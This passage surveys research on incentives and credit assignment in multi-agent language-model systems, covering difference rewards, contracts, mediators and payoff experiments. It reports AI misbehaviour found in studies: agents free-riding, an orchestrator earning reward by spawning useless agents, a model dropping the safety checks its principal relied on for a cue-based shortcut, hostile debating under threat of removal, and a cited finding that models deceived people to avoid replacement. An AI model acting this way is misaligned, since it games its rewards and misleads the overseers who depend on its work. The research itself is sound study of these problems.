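Lazy agents have since appeared among language models. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns on a maths problem. One plans and checks progress, and the other does the calculations. Both run on the same network with different instructions, and training gives every turn of their conversation the same credit, based on whether the final answer is right.

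Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by hiding one step from the model and checking how much the model's predictions for the next step changed. Before training, both agents' steps affected the predictions. During training, the calculating agent's influence fell almost to zero, and the agent often left its turn blank or repeated what the planner had written. The table gives average scores, in percent, on seven sets of maths problems for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

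| | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Two agents, untrained | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Two agents, trained with shared credit | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Two agents, trained with revised credit | 58.4 | 62.5 |

With shared credit, the pair did worse than a single trained agent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the training algorithm, which divides the credit for a conversation by its number of turns. If a two-turn conversation and a four-turn one both reach the right answer, each turn of the shorter one gets twice as much credit. Conversations with a lazy agent tend to be shorter, so training reinforces them more. Ordinary free riding can't explain the pair's worse performance, since the agents lost no reward by making an effort and both got credit for the whole result.

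This explanation is only partly convincing. Zhang and colleagues also say that a short conversation gets a milder penalty when the answer is wrong, but dividing by fewer turns makes the penalty larger. The algorithm should therefore favour short conversations only when the answer is right.

Their revised training drops the division and gives extra credit to steps that influence the next one. It also lets the calculating agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards it if this makes a right answer more likely. Leaving out any of these changes lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on all four problem sets tested. Removing the credit for influence caused the largest drop, from 62.5 to 52.5 on AMC23, a set of problems from a school mathematics competition. A simpler remedy, telling the agents not to give trivial replies, raised the score on another set only from 74.4 to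 75.6.

A wrong step can influence the next one as much as a right one, so influence does not measure usefulness. The credit for the final answer has to discourage influential wrong steps.

### Difference rewards for language models

A difference reward measures usefulness more directly. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and gives the answer. They also had the Solver answer each question alone, to see whether the Thinker helped or did harm. The Thinker gets a positive reward if the pair is right and the Solver alone is wrong, a negative reward if the pair is wrong and the Solver alone is right, and nothing if both are right. The Solver can't be rewarded this way because there would be no answer without it, so its reward combines the joint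 and solo results.

Comparing two attempts at the same question also removes shared luck, such as an easy question, but it can add noise. If the joint and solo results vary equally, their difference varies less than the joint result only when the correlation between them is above 0.5. The same threshold determined whether paying two workers by the difference in their outputs beat paying them separately.

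The difference reward brought modest gains over the shared reward. On the problem set closest to the training data, it did better for all four models in the main experiment, by 1 to 2.2 percentage points. Across all the problem sets, it did better in 13 of 18 comparisons. With a different training algorithm, it did better in 7 of 15, worse in 5 and the same in 3. It also required extra computation for the solo answers, and using that computation for additional ordinary training might have improved results as much. Li and colleagues note that shared rewards still work well when the Solver can already answer many questions alone.

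They also tried letting the two agents rate themselves and each other. The ratings could change an agent's reward only slightly, and a higher rating increased both the credit for a right answer and the blame for a wrong one. This method did better than the shared reward in 6 of 15 comparisons and worse in 3.

Experiments with other teams of language models give some further support to difference rewards. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compared them with equal credit and an approximation to the Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over every team it could have joined. Difference rewards did best on the strictest measures and were more stable. They also need only one extra evaluation per agent, while an exact Shapley value for ten agents requires evaluating about a thousand possible teams.

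Credit assignment probably matters more when agents' contributions depend on one another. *COSAC* (2026) tested a counterfactual method on multiple-choice questions under several team rewards. One reward was the share of agents who answered correctly. Another was given only if the most common answer was right, and it increased with the number of agents who agreed on that answer. The method outperformed the others under every reward, and by the widest margin under the second, where an agent's right answer may earn nothing unless other agents give it too. But the test used only ten questions.

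### A bonus for each agent's own work

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, used the economics of public goods to design a reward for language models that work in sequence. Each model reads what came before and writes its own answer, and the last model's answer is the team's. With n agents, agent i's reward is

M·C/n + q·cᵢ·C/B − cost − P (only if C is below B).

Here C is the score of the final answer, cᵢ is the score of the agent's own answer, and B is the pass mark. The first term is an equal share of a team reward, the term with q is a bonus that grows with both the agent's own score and the team's, and P is a penalty for failing as a team. The cost rises with the quality of the agent's answer. The designer chooses M, q and P.

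Liang and colleagues prove that if M, q and P are large enough, the only equilibrium is one in which every agent contributes and the team passes. One of their conditions requires M/n to exceed the cost of one more point of quality at every quality level. In an ordinary public-goods game, this condition would prevent free riding by itself, because each member's share of what he adds would be worth more than it costs him. A designer can set M as high as she likes, whereas partners who divide their own output are fixed at M = 1.

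In the experiment, training changed the settings each model used to write its answer. The table shows the percentage of right answers with and without the whole mechanism, on general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and school maths (GSM8K). The mixed teams had one Qwen model, one Llama model and a much smaller model, SmolLM.

| Team | Each model sees | MMLU, without | MMLU, with | GSM8K, without | GSM8K, with |
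|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Previous answer | 72 | 78 | 79 | 93 |
| Mixed | All earlier answers | 71 | 72 | 77 | 96 |
| Three Qwens | Previous answer | 71 | 78 | 77 | 94 |
| Three Qwens | All earlier answers | 68 | 80 | 74 | 95 |

These are large gains, but a single Qwen model with a few worked examples scored 92 on GSM8K, so most of the improvement there only made up for what the model lost by working in a team. The comparison also turns the whole mechanism on or off, so it doesn't show whether the bonus for an agent's own work did better than a plain team reward would have.

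The order of the models made an even bigger difference, and no reward can make up for putting a weak model last. Mixed teams that ended with SmolLM scored 44 to 56 on MMLU, while those that ended with a larger model scored 69 to 78.

### Training only the manager

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes how the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI avoided the credit assignment problem. Its system has an orchestrator, which divides a task and creates other agents to work on the parts at the same time. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and kept the other agents fixed. Rewarding all the agents for the final answer would have rewarded some for poor work when the answer was right and penalized some for good work when it was wrong.

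This leaves only the orchestrator to motivate. It tended to do everything itself, so Moonshot added a reward for creating agents. The orchestrator could then earn reward by creating agents with nothing useful to do. Moonshot corrected this with a further reward for finished subtasks. It reduced both extra rewards to zero during training, so that only the quality of the result counted in the end.

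It also limited how long each task could take, counting only the slowest of the agents working in parallel. If the orchestrator takes 1 step and three agents take 10, 12 and 30, the total is 31. Dividing the same work into 17, 17 and 18 steps lowers the total to 19, while adding idle agents doesn't reduce it.

On broad searches for information, the group scored 79.0 on a combined measure of completeness and accuracy, compared with 72.8 for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times faster. The figures don't show how well training all the agents together would have worked. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) says that Moonshot hasn't published the full algorithm, which makes the result hard to reproduce.

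### Searching for contracts and rewards

When theory can't predict how agents will learn, a designer can try out contracts on them. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this in Clean-up, a game in which apples stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Five agents harvest apples, and the principal can recruit up to five cleaners and pay them by taxing the harvesters. Some economic limits apply again here: the cleaners' pay has to come from the harvest, a cleaner must expect a payoff of at least zero, and harvesters must not end up worse off.

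Testing a contract meant training the agents under it, so the search covered only 20 contracts. After the first ten, a statistical model was used to select the most promising one to try next. The best contract had five cleaners and a tax rate of only 0.04. It raised each harvester's return from 30.27 to 49.96, while each cleaner got 0.28. The cleaners thus received almost none of the gain, like agents who earn no rent. The comparison team had no cleaners, so the gain comes from the extra workers as well as the contract.

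A language model can also write the rewards. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) used Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook soup together and score 20 points for each delivery. A language model wrote four programs that gave each agent extra rewards for intermediate progress. Urgun and Gungor trained agents with each program and measured how many points they scored in the game, not counting the extra rewards. The language model then used the results to write four more programs.

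| Kitchen | Soups delivered, game's own reward | Soups delivered, best second-round program |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| Agents must pass ingredients to each other | 1.6 | 5.15 |
| Ring-shaped corridor | 0.15 | 7.65 |
| Agents with different access to ingredients | 11.55 | 19.05 |

(The figure of 0.15 is probably a misprint for 0.65, since the published score for that kitchen is 13 points.)

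The gains were proportionally largest where the agents had to coordinate most closely. Urgun and Gungor warn that extra rewards can lead agents to hoard ingredients or compete with each other, so they checked whether the two agents' extra rewards rose and fell together. This became more common in three of the four kitchens. But they picked the best of several training runs and reported the spread between games rather than between runs, so some of the improvement may be luck. *GARDEN* (2026) reuses one such program, unchanged, in related scenarios that weren't available when the language model wrote it.

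### Competition during training

Few experiments have directly tested rewarding agents by rank in training. Designers need rank-based rewards less than employers do, because a difference reward can filter out shared luck without giving agents a reason to harm each other.

*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) uses something closer to a market, in which agents bid for the chance to act. Each agent that acts passes a fraction of the value it receives to the agent that acted before it. Suppose three agents act in turn, the task earns a reward of 1 at the end, and each agent passes back half of what it receives. The third agent keeps 0.5, the second keeps 0.25 and the first keeps 0.125. No agent acted before the first, so the system discards the remaining 0.125.

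These rewards never add up to more than the value of the result, although nothing in training requires this. Early agents get credit for work that produces results later, and the designer doesn't have to rerun the task without them to measure their contribution. But the credit depends on the bids and the order of work, so an agent whose early step was essential may get much less than one that only finished the job.

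## Language models facing stated incentives

Training changes a model until it does what earns reward. A firm that uses a finished model often can't retrain it, but it can tell the model what each choice will earn. Economic theory predicts how an agent that wants the payoff would respond, and researchers have begun to test whether language models respond the same way.

### Paying to warn another agent

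*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turned hidden effort in a team into a text game called the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. In the main version, each of two agents chooses among several options whose values it can see. One of those options is secretly dangerous, and only the other agent can find out which. To do so, it must pay a query cost k and give up the chance to earn 0.35 by answering a question of its own. It can then post an anonymous warning before both agents choose. An agent earns 0.15 for picking its best safe option, and the team earns a reward if both do.

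To isolate the incentive to help, Malenfant first scripted the partner. The model being tested always got its 0.15, and the team succeeded if and only if the model queried. Success was worth 1 to the pair, and the model received a share α of it. Its payoffs were therefore:

- 0.15 + α − k if it queried;
- 0.15 + 0.35 if it answered its own question.

A selfish agent should help by querying when its share α is above 0.35 + k, where k is the query cost. With a query cost of 0.10, the threshold is 0.45. At a share of 0.40, the agent would lose 0.05 by helping, although the pair would gain 0.70, including the 0.15 its partner would earn for a safe choice. Holmström's theorem on teams rests on this gap between private and total gain.

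Each of five models made 3,015 such decisions, across nine query costs and a range of shares. For three of them, Malenfant could estimate the share at which the model began to help more than half the time. These estimates differed from the predicted share by an average of 0.013 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows how often the models queried when querying would lose them 0.05, make no difference or gain them 0.05. The last two columns come from the full game, with no scripted partner and a query cost of 0.10. All figures in the table are percentages.

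| Model | Queries at a loss of 0.05 | Queries when indifferent | Queries at a gain of 0.05 | Queries in full game | Team success in full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 69 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 78 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0 | 3 | 99.8 | 44 | 20 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | over 50 | over 50 | over 50 | 51 | 22 |
| Fable 5 | over 50 | over 50 | over 50 | 27 | 0 |

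Fable 5, also from Anthropic, queried in 97.9 percent of the cases where this lowered its own payoff. It answered every test question about the payoffs correctly, so it had not misread them. In its written reasons, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent from a dangerous choice. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also helped more than half the time throughout, but it did so 23 percentage points more often at high shares than at low ones.

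Opus is harder to classify. It queried in 46 percent of all the cases where querying would not benefit it, but in only 15 percent of those where it would lose just 0.05. It must therefore have helped more often when it stood to lose more, which a selfish agent would not do. The small average error reflects its behaviour near the predicted share and is little guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

In the full game, each agent is also uncertain whether its partner will query. If each agent gets half of the team's reward and a query costs 0.10, each gets 0.55 when both query and 0.35 when neither does. An agent that queries alone gets −0.10, while its partner gets 0.50. There are two equilibria, one where both agents query and one where neither does. Querying has the higher expected payoff only if the partner is more than 90 percent likely to query too.

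When Malenfant raised the query cost in the full game, Fable stopped acting generously. It queried 56 percent of the time when queries were free, 6 percent at a cost of 0.15 and never at 0.40. Sol had followed its own payoff closely with the scripted partner, but in the full game it cooperated more than a selfish agent would. Above a cost of 0.15, a selfish agent should not query even if its partner certainly will, though up to 0.30 the pair is better off if both query. Sol still queried 70 percent of the time at 0.30, and only 4 percent at 0.40. The full game's score averages both agents' rewards, which may have led Sol to act in the pair's interest.

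These models were therefore not consistently selfish or helpful across both versions. Some of the failures in the full game may not have been choices, since more than half of Fable's and Muse's episodes there broke the required format.

### A cue that replaced helping

Malenfant also tried to improve the models' instructions with GEPA, a method in which a model reads records of its own attempts and their scores and then rewrites its prompt. Muse's team success rose from 22.2 percent to 100 percent, while its queries, which looked for dangers on teammates' behalf, fell from 51.1 percent to 0.3 percent.

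Muse had learned that, in this version of the game, the option with the highest visible value was always the dangerous one. Nobody told the models this, but it showed in the scores over many episodes. All three of Muse's optimised prompts included an instruction to avoid the top option and take the next best.

Malenfant then kept the prompts fixed and changed the cue. When the danger no longer depended on an option's value, team success fell to 12.5 percent, compared with 89 percent for Muse with its original prompt. When the lowest-valued option was always the dangerous one, success fell to zero, compared with 100 percent for the original prompt. This last version is easy even for an agent with no information, because the highest-valued option is always right, but the learned rule made Muse avoid that option.

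Opus's three optimised prompts also all reached 100 percent, so the team's original results could not distinguish them. One made Opus query every time and kept succeeding after both changes. The other two relied on the cue and failed just as Muse's had.

Charging agents for queries made the shortcut more attractive. An agent that knows the cue can also answer its own question, so it can earn 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1.00, compared with 0.55 when both agents query. If the cue were permanent, using it would be a cheaper way to do the job. But a principal who rewards only team success gets whatever behaviour succeeded under past conditions, and she may not notice that the agents have stopped making the checks she was counting on.

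### Crediting information that changes the result

Malenfant's alternative, called CREDIT, builds four versions of each training episode. The agents see the same text in all four, but the dangerous options differ, so no rule based on visible values can solve every version. The method then replays each episode twice, once with the agent's query and once with the best action that doesn't involve querying. The agent gets credit only if it queries in all four versions and the query improves the score in each, and the credit equals the smallest of the four improvements.

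This resembles a difference reward, but uses the worst case instead of the actual one. CREDIT also trains the steps separately before combining them, so that the agent still gets credit for a useful query even if it later words its warning badly.

With CREDIT prompts, Muse and Opus queried every time and always succeeded, whichever way the cue pointed. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B teams succeeded 42 percent of the time under CREDIT and 3 percent under ordinary GEPA, and they often failed because one agent didn't pass on or use what another had found.

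But the agents also learned to query when it was pointless. In the version where the top option is always safe, Opus still made queries, although each one carried a penalty and none improved the score. CREDIT also requires a designer who knows the hidden dangers during training, can replay episodes, and decides in advance that querying is the behaviour she wants.

### Contracts, mediators and repetition

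The payoffs in these experiments were fixed, but agents can also change payoffs by making agreements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such arrangements in four games where each agent gains by not cooperating: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by undercutting the other. The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, all instructed to maximise their own points.

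In the prisoner's dilemma they used, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. The arrangements work as follows:

- Under a contract, the agents agree on payments that depend on what each does. If a lone defector must pay the other agent 1.5, cooperating is better whatever the other does.
- A mediator acts for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read. It can cooperate when both delegate and defect when only one does, so an agent can safely delegate.
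- With repetition, the same agents meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and can punish a past defection.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these can sustain full cooperation as an equilibrium, although universal defection is also an equilibrium. In practice, their results differed widely. In the table, 0 is the average payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the average payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that score best.

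| Arrangement | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without an arrangement, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. Repetition worked much less well when partners changed. Even when the models could read a new partner's record, the score was only 0.23 to 0.32. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet.

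Contracts probably did best because they required the least judgement from the agents. Each agent proposed a contract and the group voted, so the group needed only one good proposal. Once everyone had accepted it, cooperating was often the best choice whatever the others did. A mediator's plan helped only agents that chose to delegate, and GPT-4o and Qwen often did not.

The payments between agents in these contracts are side-contracts, which help a principal who wants the agents to cooperate on her project. If she pays by rank, the agents' skill at making such contracts could also help them agree not to work. Tewolde and colleagues warn about collusion, but their tests did not include a principal whom the agents could exploit.

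### When a contract cannot cover every case

Contracts in these games could list every possible action, which real contracts rarely can. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue that incentives alone must fall short when contracts are incomplete in this way. Suppose one software customer needs a quick repair and another needs a careful rewrite, but the contract has no terms that separate the two cases. The payments must then be the same in both, though the best work differs.

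Their theorem covers any set of rules M that treats such cases alike. For each state of the world, they subtract the agents' total payoff in the best equilibrium under M from the highest total the agents could reach. The cooperation gap is the average of this difference, and they prove that it is positive for every such M.

The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the main assumption. Huang and colleagues assume that, under every M, there are states with positive probability in which no efficient set of actions is an equilibrium. The gap is positive in those states and never negative in the others, so its average is positive. Holmström derived his impossibility result from budget balance, whereas Huang and colleagues assume that some states have no efficient equilibrium. They acknowledge that this assumption does not hold when contracts can cover everything, or when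 unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. The theorem therefore gives a reason to ask whether a particular contract leaves out something important, but it does not prove that every real contract does.

Their remedy is to use agents that care about others' payoffs as well as their own. If the agents care enough, the efficient actions become an equilibrium in social dilemmas without any payment.

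To test this, Huang and colleagues added a hidden choice between high and low effort to the prisoner's dilemma and to the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating benefits an agent only if the other agent cooperates too. Contracts could depend on whether an agent cooperated, but not on its effort. In some games nobody enforced the agents' agreement, and in others a coding agent turned it into a program that enforced it. The table shows the average score of five models in the prisoner's dilemma. A score of 100 means they always reached the best joint outcome.

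| | Told to maximise own payoff | Told neither | Told to maximise group's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 | 9 | 99.5 |
| Unenforced agreement | 10 | 89 | 100 |
| Enforced contract | 39 | 87 | 99.9 |

Selfish agents under an enforced contract usually cooperated, because the contract could punish defection, but many then chose low effort. The gap between selfish and group-minded agents was about 60 points. When effort was not part of the game, the gap was 16 points, which could be due to chance. This fits the theory that agents cut back on whatever a contract leaves out.

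The case for group-minded agents is weaker than it looks, because telling a model to maximise the group's payoff in a game that states every payoff comes close to telling it which action to choose. The middle column is more surprising, because selfish players of a one-off game should ignore an unenforced agreement. Models given neither instruction scored 89 after such an agreement, far more than selfish models scored with an enforced contract.

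Huang and colleagues also had agents fish from a shared lake for several months, with each group agreeing on catch limits. Making all five agents group-minded raised the total catch much more than an unenforced agreement did. When the fish stock grew predictably, the agents could have written an ideal contract, but enforced contracts lowered the catch because the agents drafted them badly, setting very cautious limits and rarely revising them. Huang and colleagues add that a single selfish agent can ruin a group of generous ones, so members would need some way to check one another.

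### Competing for rank

Lazear and Rosen's central prediction is that effort rises with the prize spread. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test this on language models by charging them for effort and varying the prizes. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed 15 comparisons of language models with people in strategic games. None covered Tullock contests or all-pay auctions, two standard contests in which everyone pays to compete and only the winner gets the prize.

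A few experiments put models in competition. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), groups of four or ten models debated a question. Some groups were told that only one participant could win and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". Another model rated their answers for exaggeration, flattery, personal attacks and inflammatory language. In four-model debates on social topics, the combined score for this behaviour rose from 0.27 to 1.18 under these instructions, while factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26. On hard research questions with one right answer, the share of correct answers fell only from 0.24 to 0.20.

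People in tournaments also marked down their rivals' work when they could judge it, so the attacks are not unique to models. But the debate had no cost of effort and no prize spread, and the instructions introduced the rivalry and the threat of removal together, so either could have caused the change. Adding a neutral judge that commented on each round reduced the hostile behaviour but also lowered accuracy on the research questions to 0.10.

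In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed for points by choosing posts, and each knew the others' standing. The agents that chose the fewest harmful posts finished at the top, and nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful choices. Agents chose harmful content in 63 percent of rounds after losing a post to moderators, compared with 35 percent after a clean round. The agents most inclined to choose harmful posts also lost posts most often, so this difference doesn't show that punishment backfired.

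*Not Yet* (2026) describes a contest that awarded prize points for the top 100 places, in which strategies written by people beat those written by language models. The contest tested how well the entrants planned, not whether the prizes made them try harder.

### Whether a stated payoff motivates a model

Many firms now have one model hand out tasks to others and combine their work. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that such systems meet both conditions for moral hazard. First, the supervising model can't observe all of the other models' information or actions. Each has its own instructions and tools, its internal calculations are hard to interpret, and reading its full record can take as much work as doing the task. Second, the models' goals may conflict with the supervisor's. Rauba and colleagues cite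 tests in which models hid information or deceived people to avoid replacement.

Economic theory assumes that agents maximise their payoffs, which even people often fail to do, so it may not describe language models. Rauba and colleagues reply that the assumption suits models better than people, because developers train models to optimise an objective. But that objective may differ from the payoff stated in a prompt. For example, training a model to give answers that people approve of does not by itself train it to maximise points or dollars.

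*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) argues that it is reasonable to treat an AI agent as maximising its payment minus its costs, partly because the company behind it does. This is a good reason to expect the company to respond to a contract, for instance by using a cheaper model when nobody can tell the difference, but a weaker reason to expect the model to work harder when a user promises it money.

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested whether promising language models money for each right answer makes them more accurate. They gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a table and solving small Sudoku puzzles. The promise had no detectable effect on accuracy. Without it, the models were right only 25 to 37 percent of the time on three of the tasks, so there was room for improvement.

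The experiment, however, gave the models little chance to try harder. Belotti and colleagues had already set reasoning to high for every model where it could be adjusted. They also limited the length of responses and counted any that exceeded the limit as wrong. A fairer test would let the model decide how long to work.

Models do seem to respond when they have such a choice. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulated a labour market in which agents spent more on training when their pay depended on quality than when they received a flat fee. The models could still be following instructions or repeating familiar answers. Teo argues that in well-known games, models largely reproduce solutions from the texts they learned from. That is less likely in Malenfant's new game, though its arithmetic is simple enough that a model could be merely following instructions.

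In Huang and colleagues' experiment, scores in the prisoner's dilemma were 10 or 89 depending on whether the prompt told models to maximise their own payoff, with the same payoffs and the same kind of unenforced agreement. A principal who writes her agents' instructions may therefore get more from changing those than from changing what she offers to pay. If someone else owns the agents and writes their instructions, the principal's payments can still influence what the owner tells them to do.
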